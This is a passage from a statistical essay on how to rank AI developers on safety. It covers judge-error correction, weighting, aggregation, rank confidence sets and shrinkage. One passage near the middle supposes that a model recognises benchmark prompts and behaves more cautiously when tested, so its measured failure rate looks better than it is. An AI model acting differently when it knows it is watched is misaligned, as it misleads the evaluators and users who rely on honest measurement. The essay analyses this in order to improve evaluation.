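$$\hat p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

This correction comes from epidemiology, where it adjusts for errors in diagnostic tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges, estimating the judge's error rates from a calibration set of answers that people have also labelled. They show that uncorrected scores overstate low rates and understate high ones. The bias changes direction at $p = f/(f + 1 - t)$.

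*SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, provides real numbers for an example. Annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses that people considered unsafe, so $t$ is 0.984, and 43 of the 314 that people considered safe, so $f$ is 0.137. If the same judge flagged 200 of 1,000 answers in a new test, the corrected failure rate would be

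$$\frac{0.200 - 0.137}{0.984 - 0.137} \approx 0.074$$

About 127 of the 200 flags would be false alarms.

The correction also makes the estimate noisier, because $t$ and $f$ are estimates too. With $m_0$ safe and $m_1$ unsafe answers in the calibration set, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive is

$$\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\hat p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \hat p^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1}\right]$$

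In the example, this gives a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% interval from about 2% to 13%. Two thirds of the variance comes from estimating $f$ with 314 safe answers, so even unlimited new prompts would only reduce the standard error to 2.1 points. The tester would do better to have people label more safe answers. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) addresses the related problem of certification, which involves testing whether a model's rate of unsafe responses exceeds a chosen limit when the judge is imperfect.

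The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the new test. At the old rates, it should flag about 137 of the 1,000 answers even if every one was safe. If it had flagged only 50, the corrected rate would be minus 10%, a sign that the old error rates didn't apply.

Judges vary a lot in the kinds of errors they make. The one in *SARSteer* made 14 false alarms for every miss, whereas Fanar, one of the judges in the human rights benchmark *UDHRBench* (2026), missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm when it had no worked examples to follow. Accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. The models that Zeng and colleagues tested were also less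 likely to refuse requests for advice in regulated industries, so judges may be weakest in the areas where models most need checking.

A judge that agreed well with human labels in a validation study may be less accurate in later tests. Zeng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 between their judge, GPT-4o, and human labels, but they tested the models of 2024, and newer models may write answers that are harder for the judge to classify. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited safety judges on 6,442 human-verified samples and found that their mistakes inflate the reported success of attacks. An attack can seem to work better because it produces safe answers that the judge mistakes for unsafe ones. Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, it has a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten safe answers to the same prompt.

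Comparisons between developers are especially prone to error because the judge's error rates can differ between models. Suppose two models both fail 5% of the time, and the judge catches 95% of failures by either. It wrongly flags 2% of the first model's safe answers but 5% of the second's, perhaps because the second model discusses the dangerous topic while declining to help. A tester who measured the judge's error rates on the first model and used them to correct both scores would get failure rates of 5.0% and 8.1%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the bias from sharing a calibration in this way grows as $t - f$ shrinks. In his case study of two small models answering knowledge questions, one shared correction ranked the wrong model first with high confidence. His remedy is to check the judge against human labels for each model separately,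 which costs more but is hard to avoid if the results will be used to rank developers.

The correction also treats human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, which is a strong assumption about safety. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm within their own field, and that he needed training sessions and several rounds of labelling to reach acceptable agreement. Another thought that benchmarks should represent the range of opinion instead of forcing a consensus. If she is right, a judge has no single pair of error rates, because $t$ and $f$ depend on whose labels the tester uses.

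### What counts as one observation

A standard error also depends on what the analyst counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) demonstrated this in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Safety benchmarks raise the same statistical problem. Each of 15 models answered 100 sampled questions from each of 57 subjects, with 100 variants of the prompt, giving 570,000 answers per model. Neuhof and Benjamini used these answers to work out the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold.

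Treating every answer as a separate observation gave each model only one possible rank, so the order looked certain. Treating each subject's average as one observation made the models' ranges of possible ranks overlap, and three models could each have been fourth. The models' average scores were the same in both analyses. Using the prompt variants as observations made the order look almost certain again, even with only 57 variants. The uncertainty in the subject-level analysis therefore came from differences between subjects, not simply from having fewer observations.

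An analysis that treats single answers as the unit shows which model did better on this particular set of questions, while one that treats subjects as the unit shows which model would probably do better on knowledge in general, including subjects that the test left out. People who consult safety ratings usually want the second kind of result, because they don't expect misuse to be limited to the benchmark's categories. For that purpose, a test with thousands of prompts is still a small sample if the prompts cover only a few hazards.

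HELM Safety uses only five tests. The largest gap between any two of its scores is Alibaba Cloud's lead of 0.31 over Mistral. The differences between the two companies on the five tests are 0.52, 0.09, 0.80, 0.09 and 0.03. If each test counts as one observation, the average difference has a standard error of 0.15. With so few observations, the 95% interval runs from about -0.12 to 0.73 and includes zero. This calculation is crude, since Stanford chose the tests deliberately and Alibaba Cloud did better on all of them. Still, smaller gaps, such as OpenAI's lead of 0.01 over Anthropic, are weak evidence about untested hazards.

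A difference can also be statistically clear but too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini repeated their analysis, this time counting one model as better only if it led by more than two percentage points. The ranges of ranks then overlapped even when single answers were the unit of analysis.

### How far a benchmark score describes a developer

Most safety benchmarks give little information about these uncertainties. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. In benchmarks without severity levels, a mildly rude answer and usable instructions for a weapon could each count as one failure. The review also found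 that 81% test only risks that researchers already understand, using fixed prompts.

How often users get unsafe answers also depends on what they ask, so it can differ from the failure rate on test prompts. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in each category by how common requests in that category are in real conversations. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 80.6% of AIR-Bench prompts on violence and extremism and 84.8% of those on sexual content. Requests for sexual content were about seven times as common, so the formula gives unsafe answers about sexual content in 0.90% of all conversations, against 0.15% for violence. (The paper prints 0.12% and 1.15%, which do not follow from its inputs.) The formula assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the test prompts, which is doubtful, but it is better than treating every category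 as equally common.

A model can also score well on a safety test because it refuses too much. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 has the best AIR-Bench score, 0.94, but the worst XSTest score, 0.46. XSTest measures whether a model balances harmlessness with helpfulness, so GLM 5.1 may refuse too much. Zeng and colleagues accept that refusing everything is not ideal, but a model that did so would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench.

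Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers, who had doubts about whether results hold outside the test (external validity). They worried mainly that models train on published prompts, that AI developers optimise for whatever a benchmark measures, and that scores bunch together near the top. One said that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it, but he was the only one who regularly updated his benchmark. Those working in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. These five people were recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts and can't represent the field.

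Even a perfect benchmark would measure only one of the several models a developer sells. Each of FLI's tables has one model per company, but the model can differ between tables. The HELM scores for xAI are for Grok 4.3, while the sheet on fine-tuning covers Grok 4.2 and the risk assessment sheets cover Grok 4.1. Anthropic's scores are for Opus 4.7, although the company released another model, Fable 5, to the public in June, before FLI published the index. However many prompts a test uses, one model's result is a sample of one from its developer, which is a source of error unless the differences between the developer's models are small.

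Safeguards outside the model also complicate the comparison. Companies can add filters that block dangerous requests or answers, but outside evaluators of Google DeepMind's models, for example, test with those filters switched off. Their results describe the bare model rather than the product most customers use. Open-weight models, by contrast, can be less safe in use than in tests. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their frontier models without protection against tampering, so a good score for the original doesn't apply to a copy whose safety training someone has removed.

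Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave more cautiously than it would with a real user. Benchmark prompts are probably easy to recognise, since Zeng and colleagues wrote theirs so that the risky intention would be clear. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of risky requests in ordinary use, but recognises 60% of test prompts and never fails on those. Its measured failure rate will be 0.8%, so it will rank above a safer model that has a true rate of 1% and never recognises tests. Adding more prompts would not correct this bias and would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

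A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. According to FLI, Meta had Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examine Muse Spark for awareness of evaluation before releasing it. A tester can estimate the effect by sending the same requests in two forms, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like ordinary use, and comparing the failure rates. If the gap differs between developers, their benchmark scores can't be compared without correcting for it.

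## How weights and aggregation change the order

More graders and more test prompts make scores more accurate, but whoever runs a rating still has to decide how much each score counts. Two people who agree about what two companies do can still rank them differently if one cares more about safeguards and the other about governance. Better measurement therefore won't remove all the uncertainty about who is ahead, because part of it is disagreement over values.

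SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks are a good example because Stelling and colleagues publish the scores (in %) for all four dimensions.

| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.25 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.25 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21.25 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20.50 |

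Suppose a reader thinks that a company can't manage a risk it hasn't identified, and so gives identification a weight of 0.4 and the other dimensions 0.2 each. Anthropic's score becomes

$$0.4 \times 26 + 0.2 \times (21 + 41 + 49) = 32.6$$

and OpenAI's becomes 33.0, so OpenAI takes first place. Another reader might care most about treatment, the measures that actually contain a risk. If treatment gets 0.4 and the rest 0.2 each, Google DeepMind overtakes Meta by 21.8 to 21.0.

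SaferAI prints whole percentages, and rounding alone could explain leads this small. Heavier weights produce leads too large for rounding to explain. With half the weight on identification, OpenAI leads by 1.3 points, and with half on treatment, Google DeepMind leads by 1.8. If the other three dimensions are weighted equally, OpenAI takes the lead when identification reaches 36% of the weight, and Google DeepMind does when treatment reaches 32%, neither of which is an extreme weighting.

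### Equal weights are still weights

The standard guide to these problems is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for people who rank countries. It calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. Factor analysis, for instance, derives weights from the correlations between indicators, which corrects for overlap but doesn't show which indicators matter. Research into which practices prevent accidents could narrow the disagreement about safety ratings, but people would still differ over how to compare harms such as biased answers and a small chance of catastrophe.

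Equal weighting still requires a judgement about what to weight equally. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives each of its six domains a sixth of the total weight. If its 37 indicators counted equally instead, the information sharing domain would have 27% of the weight and the governance domain 11%.

Weights inside a domain or dimension matter too. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), an evidence sheet that follows SaferAI's scheme, gives identification 25% of the total weight and the search for previously unknown risks 20% of that, or 5% of a company's score. Someone who expects the worst danger to be one nobody has listed yet would surely give that search more weight.

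In a weighted average, the weights determine how large a gain in one category makes up for a loss in another. With equal weights, one extra point on treatment makes up for one point lost on governance, whatever the company's starting scores. People usually choose weights to reflect how important each category is, and may not have meant to accept that tradeoff.

### How much strength can offset weakness

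An arithmetic mean lets a high score in one area make up fully for a low score in another. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and, with four equally weighted dimensions, takes the fourth root, so one very low score pulls the result down sharply. A minimum-score rule counts only a company's worst dimension and allows no offsetting at all. Applied to SaferAI's scores with equal weights, the rules give:

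| Developer | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.25 | 32.4 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 33.25 | 33.0 | 28 |
| Meta | 21.25 | 20.8 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.50 | 19.7 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 18.25 | 15.9 | 7 |
| Amazon | 17.75 | 17.1 | 11 |
| xAI | 16.00 | 13.9 | 5 |
| NVIDIA | 15.50 | 14.9 | 11 |

OpenAI leads under both of the stricter rules because its scores are more even than Anthropic's. xAI ranks eighth of the twelve companies by arithmetic mean but ties with Cohere for last under the minimum rule, because its framework scores only 5% on treatment.

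The right rule for combining scores depends on how the practices being scored affect risk. If thieves can copy a model, the safeguards on the company's own website offer little protection against them, so a rule closer to taking the lowest score makes sense. If two practices do the same job, it is harmless to let a high score on one offset a low score on the other. Stelling and colleagues go further for some criteria and take the higher of two scores, so a company without robust internal evaluations can still get full marks by having outsiders do them.

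The OECD points out that the aggregation rule also changes how much a developer gains from improving each dimension. Under an arithmetic mean, ten more points on any dimension add 2.5 to Google DeepMind's total. Under a geometric mean, ten more points on governance, its weakest dimension, add 3.2, and ten more on treatment, its strongest, add 1.6.

The stricter rules also have drawbacks. A minimum uses only the lowest of the four scores, which is the one most likely to be low by bad luck, so noise tends to push the result down. A geometric mean needs a scale with a meaningful zero. On SaferAI's scale, zero means that a framework doesn't mention something, but an F on FLI's scale is zero only by convention, and a single domain average of exactly zero would make a company's overall score zero however well it did in the other domains.

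Another option is to compare companies in pairs and give each dimension's weight to the company that scores higher on it. The weights then do express importance, because the size of a lead no longer counts. With equal weights, Meta beats Google DeepMind by three dimensions to one, and Anthropic ties with OpenAI. But Meta's one-point lead on identification counts as much as Google DeepMind's seven-point lead on treatment, which seems a drawback when the scores are noisy. The method can also produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

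### Comparisons that need no agreed weights

Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. One company dominates another if it scores at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. OpenAI dominates Meta in SaferAI's table, so no choice of weights can put Meta ahead. OpenAI also stays ahead under every aggregation rule in the table above.

The twelve companies form 66 pairs, and dominance orders 33 of them (four of those rely on a tie between rounded scores). Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that no other company dominates, so one of them comes first under any weights. Dominance does not order the other 33 pairs. For example, Meta beats xAI by 1, 6 and 15 points on three dimensions but trails by one point on governance.

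"Benefit of the doubt" weighting settles every pair by giving each company the weights that flatter it most. Write $s_{iq}$ for developer $i$'s score on dimension $q$ and $w_q$ for the weight. Developer $i$'s result is the solution of a linear programme:

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_q w_q s_{iq} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_q w_q s_{kq} \le 1 \ \text{ for every developer } k, \qquad w_q \ge 0$$

The constraint stops the chosen weights from giving anyone, including developer $i$, more than 1. A result of 1 means that some set of weights puts the company first or joint first. A result of 0.75 means that even its best weights leave it with three quarters of the leader's score. (The method adapts data envelopment analysis, which can also estimate a frontier.)

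When each company is scored with the weights that favor it most, Anthropic and OpenAI both get 1. Meta gets 0.96 by putting all its weight on analysis, where it scores 27 to OpenAI's 28. No company can complain that the weights were unfair to it, which the OECD counts as a political advantage. But Google DeepMind and xAI tie at 0.75, because both do best with all their weight on analysis, where each scores 21, and xAI's 5% on treatment then doesn't affect its score. Requiring every dimension to carry at least a tenth of the weight separates them, with Google DeepMind at 0.69 and xAI at 0.63, but someone has to choose that minimum.

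The OECD lists other drawbacks. Many companies can get a perfect score of 1, several sets of weights may be equally good for the same company, and a company already at 1 can improve without raising its score. For safety ratings, the worst problem is probably that the method rewards companies for whatever they already do well.

### Reporting how far the order depends on the weights

If a rating's publisher can't justify one set of weights, it can show what happens under many:

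1. Decide which weights a reasonable person could hold.
2. Draw several thousand sets at random from that range. To cover all possible weights evenly, draw an exponential random number for each dimension and divide each number by their total.
3. Recompute every company's score and rank for each set.
4. Publish the share of draws in which each company holds each rank.

With only four dimensions, a formula gives the exact shares that such draws would approach. For the four companies in the first table, over all possible weights, they are:

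| Developer | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 57% | 41% | 2% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 43% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 0% | 2% | 65% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 33% | 67% |

The 57% is the share of possible weightings that favour Anthropic, not the probability that Anthropic has the better framework. It depends heavily on the range of weights allowed in step 1. Anthropic's share rises to 63% if every dimension must have at least a tenth of the weight, and to 92% if the minimum is a fifth. With the same minimums, Meta's share against Google DeepMind rises from 67% to 74% and then 94%. A publisher should therefore state the range of weights used and, ideally, try more than one. Noise in the scores would further widen the range of possible ranks.

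Experts could supply the range of weights. In the budget allocation method that the OECD describes, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators. The method works for up to about a dozen indicators, so FLI's reviewers could use it to weight the six domains but would struggle to use it for the 37 indicators. Reviewers now choose their own weights within each domain and submit only a grade, so when two of them disagree, a reader can't tell whether they judged the evidence differently or weighted the indicators differently. A standard error computed from their grades would treat both kinds of disagreement as noise.

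The OECD tested the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators such as patents and internet use. It varied the weights, the aggregation rule, the method for putting indicators on a common scale, and which indicator, if any, to leave out. On average, the 23 countries moved almost three places from their original rank. The aggregation rule mattered most, and countries in the middle of the table moved furthest. South Korea came fifth by arithmetic mean but sixteenth by geometric mean, probably because it scored very low on internet use and royalties. The ranking changed much less when the analysts used only the arithmetic mean. Anyone who wants to check an index can use the *COIN Tool* from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which implements many of the OECD handbook's recommendations.

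### Why ratings disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch and FLI put Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both give Google DeepMind 20%, but the two figures are unrelated. Stein-Perlman announced the current version of AI Lab Watch in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, and one reader asked what a score of 37% or 50% was supposed to mean. Such a score means little without the criteria and weights behind it, and Stein-Perlman weights each item by how important he thinks it is.

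Stelling and colleagues conclude that the ratings complement one another, since the other two also count safety research and the documents that accompany models, while SaferAI counts neither. This is largely persuasive, though leaving something out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, included other public documents. SaferAI dropped them partly because companies publish very different amounts, which could favour the larger ones.

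Results from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) support the explanation. In summer 2026, FLI graded Google DeepMind above Meta in all six domains, so no reweighting of those domains could put Meta ahead, as SaferAI does. The difference must come from what goes into the domains or from how reviewers judged it. FLI's 2025 evidence sheet on risk identification has Meta well ahead, 33% to 17%, even though FLI rated Google DeepMind higher overall that summer, at 1.76 to 1.06. Both organisations' material therefore favoured Meta on identifying risks in a framework, though FLI's sheet borrows SaferAI's scheme.

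Different subject matter can't fully explain the disagreement, because FLI's safety frameworks domain covers the same four dimensions as SaferAI's rating, and there Google DeepMind has a C and Meta a C-. Both companies have published fuller frameworks since SaferAI scored them, which could account for the reversal, as could the FLI reviewers' choice of weights. SaferAI's one-point gap also depends on its weights, and it reverses when treatment gets a third of the total.

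## Ranking developers with stated uncertainty

Even people who accept a rating's weights can't be sure it ranks developers in the right order, because every score contains noise. Axios reported that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index and that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. A developer's rank is often less certain than its score, because the rank also depends on errors in other developers' scores. A rank confidence set shows this uncertainty by giving the range of ranks consistent with the data at a stated confidence level, usually 95%.

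### How to build a rank confidence set

The standard method comes from Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*. A developer's rank is one more than the number of developers that are truly better. The method therefore compares the developer with each of the others and counts the differences that are too large to be noise. For one developer out of nine, the steps are:

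1. Subtract each of the other eight scores from the developer's own score.
2. Work out the standard error of each difference.
3. Put a confidence interval around each difference, wide enough that all eight intervals are right at once with 95% probability.
4. Count the rivals that are significantly better, $N_{\text{better}}$, and those that are significantly worse, $N_{\text{worse}}$. A difference is significant if its interval excludes zero.
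5. The developer's rank is then somewhere from $N_{\text{better}} + 1$ to $9 - N_{\text{worse}}$.

Step 3 is needed because eight tests, each with a 5% error rate, can have up to a 40% chance of producing at least one false result. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with eight tests each interval extends 2.73 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96.

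If the errors in the FLI scores are independent and have the standard error of 0.20 assumed earlier, each difference between two scores has a standard error of 0.28, and two developers must be about 0.77 points apart for the method to separate them. Meta scores 1.32. Anthropic and OpenAI are significantly ahead of it, by 1.34 and 0.96 points, but Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 is too small. Only DeepSeek and Mistral score significantly below Meta, so Meta's rank could be anything from 3 to 7.

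The Bonferroni correction is slightly too strict here, because all eight differences contain the same error in Meta's score. Mogstad and colleagues instead simulate random errors many times, record the largest standardised difference in each draw, and use the value that only 5% of draws exceed. For the FLI scores, this would lower the threshold from 0.77 to about 0.75, which changes none of the ranges.

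Holm's correction can narrow these ranges. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) allows a 2.5% chance of error when counting better rivals and another 2.5% when counting worse ones. On each side, the strongest difference is tested at 2.5% divided by eight, the next at 2.5% divided by seven, and so on until one fails. Anthropic's leads over the bottom six developers pass easily. The lead required has fallen to 0.63 when the procedure reaches Google DeepMind, so Anthropic's lead of 0.65 just passes. Anthropic's range shrinks from 1–3 to 1–2. Google DeepMind's shrinks from 1–4 to 1–3 because its lead over Meta also just passes. Neither improvement is robust, as both would disappear if the standard error were 0.21.

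### One developer or the whole table

A 95% set for one developer has a 5% chance of missing that developer's true rank. With nine such sets, the chance that at least one is wrong is higher. For all nine sets to be right at once with 95% probability, the method must cover all 36 pairs of developers, which raises the threshold to about 0.88.

| Developer | Score | Range for one developer | Range for all nine at once |
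|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 3–7 | 3–8 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 4–9 | 4–9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 4–9 | 4–9 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 4–9 | 4–9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 5–9 | 4–9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 5–9 | 5–9 |

(Both columns use the simple method without Holm's refinement.)

Only Meta and DeepSeek have wider ranges in the last column, since their difference of 0.85 lies between the two thresholds.

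If the winter 2025 scores had the same standard error, xAI and Meta could each have ranked anywhere from 4 to 8 among the eight companies in that edition. Either company could therefore have been fourth in either edition, so the changes in rank that Axios reported are not, on their own, evidence that the two companies changed places.

The ranges depend heavily on the assumed standard error. Meta could only be fourth if it were 0.10, but could hold any rank from first to last if it were 0.40. Mogstad and colleagues found similar contrasts in real data. In the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, developed countries' scores are far enough apart to show fairly clearly which countries do best and worst. But when they ranked every local area in the United States by how well children from poor families do as adults, they could rarely tell whether a given place was relatively good or bad.

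### Which developers could be in the top k

For readers who want a shortlist, a top-*k* confidence set contains every developer that could be among the best *k*, so it usually has more than *k* members. The simplest way to build one is to include each developer that has fewer than *k* significantly better rivals, judging significance by the threshold for the whole table (0.88).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the only candidates for first place on FLI's scale, and also for the top two. Meta is also a candidate for the top three, and every developer except Mistral is a candidate for the top four. Any of the bottom five developers could be the worst.

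Mogstad and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without such a set. An experiment in Seattle and King County offered low-income families help moving to areas where children had better prospects. Its researchers chose areas whose estimated mobility was in the top third for the county. Mogstad and colleagues found that these areas did not have statistically higher mobility than the others, so nobody can be confident that the families moved somewhere better. A developer that copied the practices of FLI's top three would run a similar but smaller risk, because the top three score well above most other developers.

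### When graders' errors are related

The ranges so far assume independent errors. The general formula for the standard error of a difference, which Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) use in *csranks*, a free software package for building rank confidence sets, is

$$\text{SE}_{ik} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_i^2 + \text{SE}_k^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}_{ik}}$$

where $\text{Cov}_{ik}$ is the covariance of the two errors. Shared graders make the covariance positive, so the difference is less noisy than the independent case implies.

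The assumed 0.20 already excludes reviewers' general strictness, so it needs no further adjustment. If it had instead come from the raw spread of their grades, and general strictness accounted for 40% of the error variance, the correlation between any two companies' errors would be 0.4. The standard error of a difference would fall from 0.28 to 0.22, and the threshold for one developer would fall from 0.77 to 0.60. Anthropic's range would narrow to 1–2, Google DeepMind's to 2–3, Meta's to 4–6 and xAI's to 5–9.

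The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could avoid estimating the correlation. For any two companies, it could subtract each reviewer's grade for one from the same reviewer's grade for the other, then compute the standard error of those differences. Subtracting removes the effect of a reviewer's general strictness. FLI could publish the 36 resulting standard errors without revealing anyone's grades.

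Errors can also be negatively correlated. If some reviewers favour companies that release their models' weights and others distrust them, the reviewers who mark Mistral up will tend to mark Anthropic down. The true range would then be wider than the one calculated by assuming independent errors.

A poorly measured developer can widen the range of possible ranks for its rivals as well as for itself. Mogstad and colleagues illustrate their method with five American localities. Albany has the lowest estimated mobility, with a standard error of only 0.002, but it could still rank either fourth or fifth. Measuring Albany more precisely would do almost nothing to narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the estimate for Jordan, the next locality up, which has a standard error of 0.050.

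### Why resampling fails near ties

The bootstrap is a more obvious way to get a range of ranks. An analyst adds fresh random noise to the published scores thousands of times, ranks the developers each time, and reports the middle 95% of each developer's ranks. The OECD has used this kind of procedure to report ranges of ranks for countries in PISA. The bootstrap works well when the true levels are far apart, but badly when some of them are equal or nearly equal.

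If all nine developers had exactly the same true level, one of them would still get the highest score by luck. The bootstrap adds noise around the published scores, so that developer would keep its lucky lead in most resamples and usually rank near the top. In a typical case its average rank over the resamples would be about 2.2, although it is no better than the others. The developer with the lowest score would likewise usually rank near the bottom. Mogstad and colleagues prove that, as the number of tied units grows, the chance that a bootstrap range of ranks contains the true rank falls to zero.

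Neuhof and Benjamini measured this failure in simulations of model leaderboards. With ties, the bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges built from pairwise tests. Without ties, the figures were 98% and 99.9%. The 66% figure is low partly because a range had to contain every rank that a tied model could share. But Mogstad and colleagues find the same failure when each tied unit has just one correct rank. The test-based ranges are more reliable, but they are wider than necessary when there are no ties. The extra width seems worth accepting for the FLI scores because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are nearly tied, at 0.01 apart.

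Failures on safety benchmarks may be so rare that the normal curve poorly describes the noise in the scores. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) deals with the same problem in ranking Australian political parties by survey support, and uses exact binomial tests instead of the normal approximation. In Greater Melbourne, the exact tests were enough to conclude that the Greens ranked fourth, while the bootstrap confidence sets for their rank ran from 3 to 7.

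The same kind of test works for two models that answer the same prompts. In the earlier example, exactly one of the two models failed on each of 20 prompts, and the second model accounted for 15 of those failures. If the models were equally safe, each failure would be equally likely to come from either model, and the second model would account for 15 or more only 2.1% of the time. An analyst can compute this probability for every pair of models, apply Holm's correction and count the significant results as before.

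### Differences too small to matter

An indifference margin prevents differences that are statistically clear but trivial from affecting the ranges. Instead of testing whether developer $i$ is better than developer $k$ at all, the analyst tests whether it is better by more than a margin $\delta$:

$$H_0: \theta_i - \theta_k \le \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \theta_i - \theta_k > \delta$$

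On FLI's scale, one step between grades, such as from C to C+, is about 0.3 points. Adding that margin raises the threshold for one developer from 0.77 to 1.07, so OpenAI's lead over Meta no longer counts and Meta's range of ranks widens from 3–7 to 2–9. The wider range is still a valid confidence set for Meta's rank, because every difference that passes the stricter test would also have passed the original one.

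Neuhof and Benjamini advise choosing the margin in advance from subject knowledge, or choosing it on one part of the data and testing on the rest. Otherwise a publisher could look at the scores first and pick a margin that separates two particular companies. Margins are most useful for large benchmarks, where standard errors are tiny, and matter less for a panel of seven reviewers, whose noise already hides most small differences.

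Failing to separate two developers also does not show that they are equal. The 95% interval for the difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, runs from -0.54 to 0.56, so either company could be more than a full grade step better than the other. To call them equivalent within 0.3 points, a publisher would need the whole interval to lie between -0.3 and 0.3, which would require a much smaller standard error.

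### Shrinking scores towards the average

Confidence sets limit how often a publisher makes false claims. Someone who needs the best single guess at each developer's true level has a different problem, and shrinkage is the usual solution. A very high score probably owes something to good luck, so the best guess is a little lower, and a very low score probably owes something to bad luck. The formula is

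$$\tilde\theta_i = \bar s + B_i (s_i - \bar s), \qquad B_i = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2 + \text{SE}_i^2}$$

Here $\bar s$ is the average score, $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the true levels, and $B_i$ is the reliability of developer $i$'s score. A perfectly reliable score does not change, and less reliable scores move closer to the average, reaching it when reliability is zero.

The nine FLI scores average 1.27. The estimated variance of the true levels is 0.68, which gives the reliability of about 0.94 found earlier. Anthropic's 2.66 becomes

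$$1.27 + 0.94 \times (2.66 - 1.27) \approx 2.58$$

and Mistral's 0.33 becomes 0.38. These are small corrections. If the standard error were 0.38, reliability would be 0.80 and Anthropic's shrunken score would be 2.38.

When all the standard errors are equal, shrinkage moves every score the same fraction of the way to the average, so the order stays the same. Unequal standard errors can change the order. Suppose two more hypothetical companies, Cedar and Elm, join the index. Only two reviewers grade Cedar, which scores 2.40 with a standard error of 0.37. All seven grade Elm, which scores 2.30 with a standard error of 0.20. Cedar's reliability is 0.83 and Elm's is 0.94, so their shrunken scores are 2.21 and 2.24, and Elm moves ahead.

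Cedar could fairly object that it earned the higher score and drops behind because other companies are worse and the publisher didn't find it more reviewers. Shrunken scores are closer to the truth on average across the whole group, but an exceptional company's shrunken score will tend to be too low. Shrinkage is therefore easier to defend for prediction than for giving each company what it has earned.

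The objection is stronger if the analyst shrinks each developer towards the average of a subgroup, such as developers from the same country. The three Chinese developers average 0.74, with a variance of 0.055, most of which would be noise. Reliability within that group is only 0.27, so Z.ai falls from 0.88 to 0.78. xAI rises from 0.65 to 0.72 because the five American developers average 1.78. Z.ai's lead over xAI shrinks from 0.23 to 0.06 purely because of where the companies are based. Three companies are also too few for this calculation. The 95% interval for the variance in the Chinese group runs from 0.015 to more than 2, which is compatible with almost any reliability.

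Even nine developers' scores give little information about the distribution that the formula assumes. If the scores were a random sample from a bell-shaped distribution, the 95% interval for its variance would run from 0.33 to 2.6. Across that interval, reliability ranges from 0.88 to 0.98, and Anthropic's shrunken score from 2.49 to 2.64. The distribution's shape is also uncertain. Three developers score above 2 and five below 0.9, with only Meta in between. If there are two clusters, shrinking every score towards 1.27 pulls the leaders towards a level that almost no developer has.

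### The probability that one developer is better

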